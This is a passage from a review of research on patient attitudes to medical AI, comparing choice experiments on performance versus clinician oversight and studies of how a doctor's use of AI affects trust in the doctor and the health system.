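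If the American scale also started at the level of a GP, improving to better than a specialist would be worth 0.325 − 0.191 = 0.134, less than the 0.184 for a clinician's presence. The relative importance of performance would fall from about 35% to 18%, while that of the clinician would rise from about 20% to 25% and rank first. Bracic and colleagues did not make these calculations, which use their published effects and assume that the other effects would have stayed the same on the shorter scale.

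So the same American answers can support either conclusion. If a hospital is choosing between tools that all perform at least as well as its doctors, the shorter scale applies, and a clinician's presence matters more than further gains in performance. The full scale applies if patients might encounter a tool that performs worse than a doctor. That can happen in a clinic as well as with a chatbot at home, since a tool that did well in its developer's tests may do badly on a particular hospital's patients.

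Raising the AI's performance from below a GP's level to a GP's level adds 0.191, reaching a specialist's level adds another 0.057, and exceeding a specialist's level adds another 0.077. The first improvement accounts for almost 60% of the performance effect. Many respondents seem to have treated a GP's competence as a minimum and cared less about improvements above it.

The effects of all the safeguards (a clinician, FDA approval, Mayo Clinic certification and local certification) sum to 0.484, well above the 0.325 for the whole range of performance. This sum is not in the paper either, and it assumes that the effects add up. Bracic and colleagues estimated each effect separately and state that their design cannot evaluate combinations of safeguards. The assumption is doubtful, because someone who already knows that the FDA has approved a tool may learn little from two more certificates.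 If only the clinician and one national approval counted, the total would be 0.184 + 0.111 = 0.295, slightly less than the effect of performance. The experiment therefore can't show whether performance or the safeguards together matter more.

The missing levels don't fully explain the Danish result. For performance to matter as much as responsibility in Denmark, a system worse than a physician would have had to be 3.2 points less attractive than one equal to a physician, which is more than five times the gap between "equal" and "significantly better". In the American experiment, the equivalent ratio was about 1.4 (0.191 divided by 0.134). If the Danes had reacted to a worse-than-physician system in the same proportion as the Americans, performance's share would have risen from 7% to about 16%, and responsibility would still have led with about 44%. This is only a rough guide because the two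 scales measure different things.

The rest of the difference probably comes from the safeguards. Bracic and colleagues varied whether a clinician was present, but none of their features specified who would answer for a wrong diagnosis, so the American experiment is a good test of clinician presence against performance but hardly tests accountability. An American who chose a visit without a clinician could still assume that the clinic would be liable, while a Dane who chose a system that was "responsible" for its own decisions could not easily assume that.

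### What the other experiments add

In most choice experiments on medical AI, respondents have not had to weigh accuracy against responsibility. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 of these experiments, which it counted as 30 "application contexts" because some covered several uses. Effectiveness, which includes accuracy, was the most important attribute in 17 of the 30. However, only five experiments included an attribute classed as responsibility. Responsibility came first in two of them, the Danish and Singaporean ones, and effectiveness came first in the other three. The remaining 14 contexts where effectiveness came first did not include responsibility, although some of those experiments did vary whether a clinician took part.

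The count of 17 has other weaknesses. Four of the contexts come from experiments with clinicians rather than patients or the public, and another four come from a single Australian study of apps for heart disease and depression. The range of levels also matters. Zhang and colleagues point to a Chinese experiment by Liu and colleagues in which accuracy ran from 60% to 100% while the time to a diagnosis ran only from 0 to 30 minutes. Results also varied with the AI's purpose. Performance came first in six of seven contexts about diagnosis, but in decision support the top factor was usually how the tool worked for its users, such as its speed or explanations.

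In *Preferences for the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, Woode, De Silva Perera and colleagues (2025) asked 2,063 Australian women aged 40 to 74 to choose between screening services that differed in, among other things, who read the mammogram, how many cancers the test missed, how many false alarms it raised and who would be held accountable. The researchers' summary for general readers, *AI and breast screening* (2026), reports that women cared most about accuracy, especially about fewer missed cancers. They also wanted clear accountability for errors and did not want AI developers to be the only ones responsible.

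This is probably the best evidence against the claim that accountability matters more than performance, because women could choose accountability and still gave accuracy more weight. Still, the reading method they liked best was a radiologist together with an AI, ahead of two radiologists or AI alone. Women who heard more from the researchers about AI's possible benefits favoured this combination over two radiologists more strongly than the other women did. Early findings from Britain, in the University of Aberdeen's *User Preferences for the Use of AI in the National Breast Screening Programme*, are similar. Women there preferred AI to take part in decisions without replacing humans, and the improvements they valued most were finding more cancers and shortening waits.

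### The price of a human reader

Relative importance is hard to interpret because it has no natural unit. If an experiment includes money or time as an attribute, researchers can express the value of a safeguard in dollars or days.

Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, measured trade-offs in days of waiting for results rather than money, because screening is free in Australia. Two specialists normally read each mammogram there. The 802 respondents chose between programmes in which AI helped both specialists, replaced one of them, identified women at very low risk so that specialists read only the other scans, or worked alone. Replacing one specialist lowered a programme's appeal by 0.300 compared with helping both, and each extra day of waiting lowered it by 0.030. On average, respondents would therefore accept AI in place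 of one specialist if their results came ten days sooner.

On average, respondents wanted results 21 days sooner to accept AI that sorted the scans and 39 days sooner to accept AI alone. The normal wait is 14 days, so no gain in speed would make up for removing the human readers for the average respondent. They would also wait an extra 28 days for an algorithm owned by the Australian health department rather than a for-profit international company. Ownership mattered even when the AI's stated accuracy was held fixed, which is unusually direct evidence for the institutional part of the claim.

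On the same scale, the whole tested range of accuracy is worth about 18 days. An AI that was more accurate than all radiologists scored 0.55 higher in appeal than one that was more accurate than 75% of them, while AI alone scored 1.153 lower than AI that helped two specialists. By the standard formula, the role of the AI accounts for about 36% of relative importance, ownership for 27% and accuracy for 17%. Zhang and colleagues list effectiveness as the most important attribute in this experiment, which looks like a mistake judging by the average results. They also count the experiment among the five with a responsibility attribute, but its closest attribute is who owns the algorithm.

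The range of accuracy is narrow here too, because even the least accurate AI offered to respondents was better than three-quarters of radiologists. To predict participation in screening, Pearce and colleagues also considered an AI more accurate than 62% of radiologists, their estimate of the technology's level at the time. They predicted that women who had been screened before would be 21.9% less likely to take part with that AI than with one more accurate than all radiologists. Replacing one specialist with AI reduced predicted participation by only 5.3%. The 62% figure is below the range that respondents saw, so the 21.9% estimate assumes that the effect of accuracy remains linear below that range.

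These averages also hide sharp disagreement. Pearce and colleagues grouped respondents by similar preferences and found that three groups fitted the choices best. Accuracy came first for about 40% of respondents, who did not clearly mind AI reading mammograms alone. Another 42% strongly opposed it. For them, moving from two specialists to AI alone lowered a programme's appeal about six times as much as going from the lowest to the highest accuracy raised it. The remaining 18% objected especially to foreign commercial ownership, but the estimates for this group are erratic and, taken literally, mean that these women preferred a less accurate AI.

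A hospital that relied on the average would therefore misjudge most of its patients. Some would accept an unsupervised AI if it were good enough, while others would want a radiologist almost however much more accurate the AI was. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, a conventional survey at a breast clinic, found a similar division. In it, 66.1% of patients preferred a radiologist even if AI were more accurate, though the question did not specify how much more accurate.

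Experiments also found that people would pay for clinician oversight. Lewandowska, Street and colleagues, in *Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment*, asked 533 Australians about AI that helps to plan cancer treatment. According to a review by Zhang and colleagues, respondents would pay about US$79 more for a system that assists a clinician than for a fully autonomous one. The review also covers an experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which 203 tuberculosis patients in China would pay about US$3.25 more for AI with a physician than for AI alone. The amounts are not comparable, because the services, incomes and price ranges differ. In each study, though, this was the largest amount that Zhang and colleagues found people would pay for any feature.

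### Accuracy against explanation

Danes and Singaporeans also gave an explanation much more weight than performance, but participants in an older British study gave performance more weight. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in February 2019, each with 18 members. A citizens' jury is a cross-section of the public that questions experts and discusses a policy. These jurors spent five days considering whether an AI should explain itself even if this makes it less accurate.

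Thirty-six jurors compared three AI systems. One explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, another gave partial explanations and matched an expert, and a third was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation. Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes and 33 chose it for matching donated kidneys to patients. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Only nine jurors chose the most accurate system for recruiting staff, and eight chose it for criminal justice.

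The jurors and the Danes both compared an AI that equals a human expert with one that is better, so the range of performance can't explain why they disagreed. The jurors gave up even a partial explanation to get the better AI. A likelier reason is that they had a specific emergency or operation in mind and had spent days hearing what an error would mean, while the Danes read short descriptions such as "somewhat better". The Danes may also have taken "no explanation available" to mean that the doctor would have nothing to tell the patient, whereas the jurors had heard evidence that most stroke patients don't ask how their doctors made the diagnosis.

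Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 members said they were uncomfortable with fully automated decisions, which makes their votes for the unexplained system more striking. The votes are evidence that informed people will give up explanations for accuracy in health care. However, the jurors did not vote on whether a doctor should check or answer for the system's output, so we don't know whether they would also give up a responsible doctor. The juries also took place when few people had conversed with an AI. Later results are mixed. In the dermatology experiment that Hekler and Buettner discuss, explainability accounted for 26.6% of relative importance and accuracy for 20.6%, and patients who had used AI before leaned even further towards explainability.

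### What imaginary choices can establish

Choice experiments are good at showing that a feature affects decisions when people know about it, and they don't require respondents to explain motives they may not know. On this evidence, patients care about both how well the AI performs and whether a doctor is in charge, and having one doesn't make them indifferent to the other.

The experiments are much less reliable at measuring how strong a preference is. Pearce and colleagues showed respondents the same question twice, and 26% chose differently the second time. On another question, one option was plainly better, and 9% picked the worse one. Such lapses don't necessarily favour either side, but they suggest that many people decided quickly or didn't have firm preferences about arrangements they had never considered. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that choice experiments in general predict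 over 93% of choices, but none of the medical AI experiments they reviewed compared what people chose on a screen with what they later did.

The experiment differs from real care most in what patients know. Bracic and colleagues told every respondent how well the AI performed, and they note that patients seldom get this information in practice. A woman who goes for a mammogram can ask whether a radiologist will read it, but she will probably never see the AI's error rate, and she could not check it if she did. She may then insist on a radiologist even if she cares most about accuracy, because the radiologist is the only sign of accuracy she has. The same person can therefore prefer clinicians in a hospital and performance in an experiment. Researchers could find out how many people this describes by telling some real patients the error rate before they choose and not telling others.

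## How does a doctor's use of AI change patients' trust in the doctor?

Patients who can't check an AI's accuracy may judge it by whether their doctor uses it. The doctor's example can raise their trust in the AI only if they don't think less of the doctor for using it. In several recent experiments, patients did think less of doctors who used AI. The effect was usually small, and it depended on what the AI did and when the doctor consulted it.

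To see how people judge a doctor they have never met, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults adverts for fictitious family doctors. Some people saw adverts that didn't mention AI. Others saw similar adverts with a statement that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Average ratings on five-point scales were:

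| Advert | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every rating in the AI rows is significantly lower than the one in the top row, so even a doctor who used AI only for paperwork lost some trust. Ratings did not differ significantly among the three uses of AI.

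The losses are small, ranging from 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations for trustworthiness. With a gap of 0.3, if we picked at random one person who saw no mention of AI and one who saw an AI advert, the first would rate the doctor as more trustworthy about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

Using adverts may also exaggerate the effect. Respondents knew almost nothing else about the doctor, so one sentence about AI made up much of their evidence, whereas a patient who has seen the same doctor for ten years has plenty of other evidence. No advert promoted a different technology, such as a new scanner, so some of the loss of trust may come from a dislike of doctors who advertise their equipment.

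### What the AI does and when the doctor looks at it

In a study by Schaffernak and colleagues, participants in Germany each read four stories about visits to an eye clinic, written as if the reader were the patient. The stories covered a screening for diabetic eye disease, a detached retina, a glaucoma check-up and a prediction of disease risk from images of the eye.

In the first experiment, 489 people read one of three versions. The doctor worked without AI, used AI that highlighted features in the retinal images ("descriptive" support), or used AI that also suggested a preliminary diagnosis ("diagnostic" support). The doctor always made the final diagnosis. People trusted a doctor who used AI as much as one who didn't, unless the AI suggested a diagnosis. On a seven-point scale, trust in the medical decisions averaged 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis.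 Ratings of the doctor's trustworthiness followed the same pattern, at 5.33, 5.40 and 4.93.

Many participants wrote that they feared the doctor would rely too much on the AI. Some suggested remedies, such as having the doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Schaffernak and colleagues tested this in the second experiment, with 570 people. In some versions the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, and in others the doctor assessed the images before consulting the AI.

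| How the doctor worked | Trust in the decisions | Trustworthiness of the provider | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.17 | 5.28 | 5.54 |
| With AI highlighting from the start | 5.51 | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Alone, then with AI highlighting | 5.54 | 5.51 | 5.84 |
| With the AI's diagnosis from the start | 4.87 | 4.86 | 5.38 |
| Alone, then with the AI's diagnosis | 5.35 | 5.36 | 5.67 |

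When the doctor saw the images and the AI's output together, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust in the decisions by 0.64 points compared with highlighting. When the doctor judged the images first, the difference shrank to 0.19 points and was no longer statistically significant. AI could also raise trust, as people trusted decisions made with highlighting significantly more than decisions made without any AI. This increase is less certain than the drop from a suggested diagnosis, because the first experiment showed a difference of only 0.09 points between highlighting and no AI.

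The remedy had two parts, because in the versions where the doctor judged first, the doctor also told the patient their judgement before looking at the AI's output. One participant found the AI reassuring "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand". A clinic that had its doctors judge first but didn't let patients see this might gain no trust from it.

The participants' average age was about 25, whereas glaucoma and diabetic eye disease mostly affect older people. Around 70% were women, and most were employees studying part-time at a German university. The researchers set the stories in unfamiliar clinics so that participants wouldn't think of their own doctors. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the relational claim is mostly about long-standing relationships, and neither these experiments nor the adverts can show what happens to those when the doctor starts to use AI.

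Real patients may not notice how their doctor uses AI. After reading four stories, 15% of respondents in the first experiment couldn't correctly report how the doctor had used AI, and 22% failed a similar check in the second. The main analyses excluded these people, but including them left the results for trust largely unchanged.

### Does it help to say that a doctor was involved?

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found no sign that people think better of an AI's advice when they learn that a doctor has checked it. If patients trust AI through a doctor, the check should have improved their opinion of the advice. In two experiments with 2,280 people in total, participants all read the same online answers to questions about colonoscopy, agoraphobia, acid reflux and giving up smoking. The answers were labelled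 as coming from a doctor, an AI, or an AI and a doctor together.

People rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, by a fifth to a third of a standard deviation. In the first experiment, adding a doctor to the AI label made no detectable difference to either rating, and the second experiment showed the same pattern. The label naming both was accurate, since ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a physician had edited it.

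The results of the labelling experiments are a problem for the relational claim. They also seem to contradict the survey by Edwards and colleagues, in which human review made patients much more likely to trust AI-written trial documents. But the surveyed patients rated every version, whereas participants in the labelling experiments saw only one label and, like most real patients, had nothing to compare it with. However, the doctor in the label was an unnamed stranger, and patients may get more reassurance from a doctor they know.

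People can also react differently to a label than to the text under it. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina in late 2023. Each member could rate replies to three messages, which asked about a prescription refill, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Clinicians had written some of the replies, and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had written the others. Regardless of who had written a reply, the survey attributed it to a clinician, a computer or nobody.

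On a five-point scale, patients rated their satisfaction 0.30 points higher for the AI's replies than for the clinicians', and their sense of being cared for 0.43 points higher. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed. Labels naming AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with labels naming the clinician. This drop did not detectably depend on who had written the reply or how serious the question was. An AI draft labeled as AI-written should therefore still score about 0.17 points higher on satisfaction than a clinician's own reply labeled as the clinician's.

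Duke's patients were somewhat less satisfied when they learned about the AI, but most stayed satisfied. With the AI label, 78.0% were satisfied, compared with 82.0% with the clinician label and 81.0% with no label. The last two figures are so close that patients probably assume a clinician wrote the message unless someone tells them otherwise. Satisfaction is not the same as trust, though, and the survey didn't measure whether patients thought less of a clinician who used AI. When Cavalier and colleagues asked patients to rank five ways of disclosing AI, the most popular first choice, with 33%, was "written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools", which keeps the doctor as the author.

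Keeping quiet about AI won't necessarily spare a clinic a loss of trust, even where the law doesn't require disclosure. Patients may suspect AI anyway, as clients did in the crisis counselling described in *Are you an AI?* (2026). Counsellors who acknowledged the suspicion and reassured the client had markedly better outcomes than those who avoided the subject. The reassurance may not explain the whole difference, because counsellors who handle that question well may also be better at the rest of the job.

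### Why would AI make a doctor seem less trustworthy?

Researchers most often propose three reasons why patients might trust a doctor less for using AI. Patients may believe that a machine ignores what is particular to them, that a doctor who needs AI must be less competent, or that the doctor will defer to the AI.

Uniqueness neglect is the belief that a machine ignores a patient's particular circumstances. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) introduced the idea in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* to explain why people preferred a human provider to an AI. Participants who saw themselves as more unusual resisted the AI more strongly. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when someone else was the patient, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

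Researchers disagree about how strong this resistance to AI is. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed three of the experiments, in which people chose between a human and an AI of equal or greater accuracy. When the AI was more accurate, people on average preferred it, with mean ratings between 4.64 and 5.97 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference. Longoni and colleagues replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (2020) that dislike of AI is one consideration among several, that better performance can outweigh it, and that they had never claimed people always reject AI.

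Uniqueness neglect explains less about trust in doctors who use AI. Schaffernak and colleagues found that a suggested diagnosis made people more likely to think the provider would overlook their circumstances (3.24 against 2.93 for highlighting in the first experiment, and 3.46 against 2.79 in the second when the doctor saw everything at once). But the difference in the first experiment was no longer significant once the researchers included people who had misremembered the AI's role. The concern is also surprising because the AI only supported a doctor's decision, the arrangement that had removed the resistance in 2019.

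People who dislike an AI may expect less of it in every respect. In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) asked 3,030 people in Germany how likely they would be to receive personalised care from a hospital that used AI. The researchers varied several details, including how often the AI made mistakes and whether it or the doctors made the decisions. For diagnosis, an AI that decided by itself lowered the expectation of personalised care by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale. An AI that made mistakes more often than doctors, rather than equally often, lowered it by 0.74 points.

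The answers about personalised care closely resembled those about risk and overall support, and Kühne and colleagues conclude that people form one general opinion of the AI. This suggests that people don't think machines in particular overlook the individual, since who decides should then have mattered most for personalised care. The study also found that reliability influenced support the most, ahead of whether doctors made the decisions. This comparison somewhat understates the value of oversight, because the experiment treated monitoring of the AI, combined with whether doctors could trace its reasoning, as a separate factor. An AI that nobody could trace or monitor lost 0.86 points of support, about as much as one that erred more often than doctors (0.78).

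Doubts about the doctor's competence are older than modern AI. *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2023) cites early research in which people judged doctors who used computerised aids less competent and professional than doctors who relied on their own judgement. The 2025 study of adverts found the same. However, AI lowered ratings of the doctor's competence no more than ratings of empathy and trustworthiness, which again looks more like a slightly worse general impression than a specific doubt about skill.

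AI can also make a professional seem more expert. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence*, showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. Viewers rated the technician's expertise higher when an AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician worked alone or had to ask the AI for help. Asking for help may make a technician seem unsure in a way that routine monitoring does not. Each combination of AI use and technician performance had only about 28 viewers.

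The idea that patients fear the doctor will defer to the AI has the best experimental support, because Schaffernak and colleagues varied the doctor's opportunity to defer and trust changed with it. A doctor who has already stated a diagnosis has less room to copy the AI's. Participants may instead have liked getting two independent opinions. If so, they should have trusted a doctor who judged first and then saw the AI's diagnosis clearly more than a doctor without AI, but the difference (5.35 against 5.17) was not significant. These results don't show whether doctors actually defer to AI.

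Patients don't always object when a doctor follows a computer's advice. They seem to mind more when a doctor stops thinking. Nurek and Kostopoulou asked 730 UK adults to imagine seeing a doctor about stomach pain and constipation. A computer program recommended a test to rule out a serious disease, and the doctor either ordered the test or didn't. Before learning the diagnosis, people were about 20 points more satisfied, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the doctor followed a recommendation for a non-invasive test. The effect was stronger among people who felt worried. The program had recommended the cautious option, so a doctor who overruled it was refusing a worried patient a test.

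Deference can't explain why AI for paperwork lowered trust, since an appointment system gives the doctor no diagnosis to copy. Those respondents may have worried about their data or about getting less of the doctor's time, or felt that using AI isn't quite proper. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations that disclosed using AI lost trust because their conduct seemed less legitimate.

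Some patients fear that AI will mean losing human connection with their doctor. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, surveyed 51 men with prostate cancer at a Belgian hospital. Of these, 45.1% were willing to have AI used in their diagnosis, 45.1% were unsure and 9.8% were unwilling. Among the 28 who were unsure or unwilling, the most common strong concern was losing human connection (52%), followed by errors and who would answer for them (48%). In interviews, one man wanted AI to remain a tool so that "you would always have a doctor in front of you". This concern is about AI replacing contact with the doctor, which might not happen even if the doctor used AI heavily, and could happen even if the doctor used it only for administration.

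### Why the experiments disagree

Not every experiment found that AI lowers trust in a doctor. In *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues (2024) analysed answers collected in April 2019 from 398 members of a patient panel at a Dutch university hospital. Some imagined being the parents of a newborn with possible sepsis, and others imagined having rheumatoid arthritis. In both scenarios, a doctor recommended a treatment with or without the help of AI.

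The doctor's use of AI made no significant difference overall to how people rated the doctor. Ratings were nearly identical in the arthritis case. In the sepsis case, median ratings out of 7 fell from 5.8 to 5.6 for competence and from 6.3 to 6.0 for integrity when the doctor used AI. Women, but not men, rated the doctor who used AI significantly lower on both measures in the sepsis case.

The study had about 92 people in each sepsis group, which gave it only about an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the American adverts, so it is weak evidence of no effect. The result for women is also uncertain. Zondag and colleagues tested whether five characteristics, such as age and sex, altered the effect on three aspects of trust in two cases. One or two of these roughly 30 tests would probably reach significance by chance.

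Schaffernak and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments conflict because they described different kinds of AI. Patients' trust in the doctor fell in experiments where the AI helped to decide, but not in those where it helped with analysis. This explanation fits their own data well but not the results from the adverts, where administrative AI lowered the doctor's trustworthiness almost as much as diagnostic AI did.

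The amount of other information probably also matters, since readers of a full consultation learn that the doctor listened, examined the patient and explained the result, while readers of an advert do not. The comparison group matters too. Nurek and Kostopoulou had no group whose doctor worked without the program, so their high satisfaction scores show that people like a doctor to heed a decision aid once it has given advice, but not that they like the doctor to have one.

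### Would patients act differently?

The adverts affected people's willingness to book more than how trustworthy the doctor seemed. Willingness to book was 0.41 standard deviations lower when the doctor used AI for treatment. People can easily pick another doctor, so even a small dislike of AI might affect bookings, at least while some doctors advertise AI and others don't.

There is weaker evidence that a doctor's use of AI makes people less willing to follow the doctor's advice. In Schaffernak and colleagues' first experiment, willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the groups (5.55 without AI, 5.62 with highlighting and 5.42 with a suggested diagnosis). In the second, people whose doctor had the AI's diagnosis from the start were about a third of a standard deviation less willing than people whose doctor had highlighting, but not significantly less willing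 than people whose doctor used no AI.

In the labelling experiments by Reis and colleagues, people said they were less willing to follow advice labelled as involving AI. The researchers then offered them a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. Among those who had read advice labelled "human", 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% for AI and 22.9% for AI with a doctor. The differences were not statistically significant. This is the only behaviour observed in any of these experiments, and it is a modest test because saving a link may show curiosity rather than trust. With 410 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real drop of about six percentage points.

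The content of health advice may matter more than its source. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice from a nurse more credible than the same kind of advice from an AI, but credibility depended more on whether the advice matched their intuitions.

All four German stories ended with a worrying result that called for action, and most people would act on such a result to be safe, even if they doubted how the doctor reached it. Schaffernak and colleagues cite a similar finding from a mammogram experiment, in which participants trusted an AI's reading less than a physician's but were still willing to have the biopsy it recommended. Distrust would be more likely to change what patients do after good news, because someone who doubts an all-clear can ask for another scan or see another doctor. Experiments on doctors who use AI have hardly tested that case.

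## Does trust in a hospital or health system carry over to its AI?

Patients often don't know who in a hospital uses AI, so any trust they have in the AI may come from their trust in the hospital or health system as a whole. In the United States, people who trust the health system are much more likely than others to trust it with AI. But surveys have not shown that one kind of trust causes the other, and many people who trust their health system still don't trust it with AI.

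### How trust might pass from an institution to its tools

Trust in a hospital might carry over to its AI through the hospital's reputation. Few patients can judge a doctor's technical skill directly. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) cites interviews by Mechanic and Meyer in which seriously ill people often judged that skill by the doctor's reputation and manner. Patients might judge a hospital's software the same way, assuming that a famous hospital wouldn't use a bad tool. Researchers could test this by attributing the same tool, with the same stated accuracy, to hospitals with different reputations.

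Trust might also depend on structural assurance, the belief that rules, checks and remedies are in place. Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that this matters most for the public. People can't assess every AI that affects them, and often don't know when they have met one, so they can only trust that somebody makes and enforces rules for AI in general. These rules reassure people only if they can see that companies are punished for breaking them. People also judge a system by the staff they meet, such as a doctor in a white coat who visibly follows its rules. Sociologists call this "facework".

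To test structural assurance, researchers could tell some people that an inspector audits a hospital's AI, or that patients harmed by it receive compensation, and tell others nothing. Bracic and colleagues came close to this by varying FDA approval in their American choice experiment, although some respondents may have treated the approval as further evidence about performance.

The effect of past care is harder to test, because researchers can't randomly assign people to bad treatment. They would have to follow the same patients for years and see whether their attitudes to AI worsen after, say, a missed diagnosis. The evidence so far comes mostly from interviews like Benjamin's. He was one of 18 Norwegian men in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, who had all agreed to the use of AI in their own diagnosis. Understanding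 how the AI worked mattered little to them, and one, Ottar, said that trust in technology "really comes down to trust in the person".

Bad experiences with AI could also damage trust in the institution. Another of the Norwegians, Alexander, said that if a doctor dismissed an AI's warning and cancer developed over the following year, his trust in the whole healthcare system would "take a hit".

### The American survey of trust in health systems

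The most direct evidence on institutional trust comes from Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*. In June and July 2023 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,039 US adults, who first watched a 90-second video about AI in health care. Of these, 65.8% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust that it would make sure an AI tool didn't harm them. "Low" covers the bottom two of four answers, so it probably includes some people with moderate trust.

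Nong and Platt then estimated how trust varied with each personal characteristic, holding the others constant, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 2 means one group's odds are twice another's.

| Characteristic | Trusts system to use AI responsibly | Trusts system to prevent harm from AI |
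|---|---|---|
| High rather than low general trust in the health system | 4.29 | 3.97 |
| Has experienced discrimination while seeking care | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Answered a question about AI correctly | 1.25 (not significant) | 1.19 (not significant) |
| Rarely or never needs help with medical instructions, rather than often or always | 0.60 (not significant) | 0.87 (not significant) |

An odds ratio of 4.29 is large. As a rough illustration, if the high-trust and low-trust groups were the same size, only about 50% of the high-trust group would trust their system to use AI responsibly, compared with about 19% of the low-trust group.

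In the study's supplement, Nong and Platt report correlations of about 0.32 between general trust in the system and answers to each of the two questions about AI. General trust therefore accounts for only about 10% of the variation in those answers, which also suggests that trust carries over only partly. The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger, because single questions with four possible answers are imprecise, and imprecision lowers correlations.

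These findings are all correlational. Trusting people may rate both hospitals and AI highly, and people alarmed by AI may have begun to think less of hospitals that use it. Part of the correlation also comes from the wording of the question. Nong and Platt asked whether people trusted *their health system* to use AI well, so someone who thought the system was careless in general had a reason to say no, whatever they thought of the AI. The result is therefore better evidence about trust in an institution's conduct than about trust in its algorithms.

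The lack of an association with knowledge of AI is also weak evidence. Respondents were asked whether it was true or false that AI tools can be programmed to recommend treatments to a doctor. Someone guessing would be right half the time on average, and the result is compatible with anything from a slight negative association to a fairly strong positive one.

### What later surveys add

Surveys from 2026 have asked related but not identical questions. *Physician versus patient use of AI for diabetes prevention* comes closest to a replication. Respondents who trusted the healthcare system were more comfortable with AI for preventing type 2 diabetes, whether a physician or the patient used it. The link is notable for tools that patients use themselves, because the health system would have less control over those tools. Perhaps people assume that doctors would still choose the tool, or perhaps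 trusting people are more comfortable with most things.

Data from a Dutch survey do not fully support the conclusion that trust in healthcare professionals shapes views of automated decisions more than trust in the technology does. Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026) drew this conclusion in *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* from the answers of 3,915 people, but they did not measure either kind of trust directly. They asked how confident people were that physicians can tell AI-generated content from human content. People whose confidence was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.12 standard deviations higher on how helpful and how fair they expected automated decisions to be. Familiarity with AI was a stronger predictor of expected helpfulness (0.18). These answers come from the first of six planned waves, and later waves could show whether people's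 views of AI change after their confidence in physicians does.

*Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, led by researchers at Stanford University, that also linked experience with AI to trust in it. Among Americans who had used AI for their own health care, 36.6% trusted it "a lot" or "a great deal" to interpret test results or scans, compared with 10.4% of those who hadn't. People who already trust AI are more likely to try it, so experience may not explain the difference.

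These results needn't contradict Nong and Platt. The Dutch and Stanford surveys mostly asked what people thought of the AI, while Nong and Platt asked what people thought their health system would do with it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may think highly of the technology without thinking any better of the hospital.

### Public health services, insurers and technology companies

If trust carries over from institutions, people should accept AI more readily from bodies they already trust. Britain offers a good comparison because surveys there have asked about many bodies at once. Understanding Patient Data, a British group that studies how patients' records are used, cites these figures from the Health Foundation, a health think tank, on who people trust with health data:

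| Body | Share with high trust |
|---|---|
| GP practices | 69% |
| Local hospitals and clinics of the National Health Service (NHS) | 68% |
| National NHS organisations | 64% |
| Health technology companies | 39% |
| National government | 34% |
| Local government | 33% |

Almost twice as many people trust the NHS with their data as trust the government, which funds it. This suggests that trust depends more on who provides their care than on whether a body is public or private. However, a patient can trust a hospital to keep records safe and still doubt the software that reads them.

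Trust in how an organization handles data seems to follow its general reputation. The second wave of a British government survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, found that trust in utility companies' data practices had fallen along with trust in the companies themselves. The report links these declines to the energy crisis and the mismanagement of sewage, neither of which had much to do with data. Because the survey shows a change over time, it is useful evidence that reputation matters, although it can't rule out other causes.

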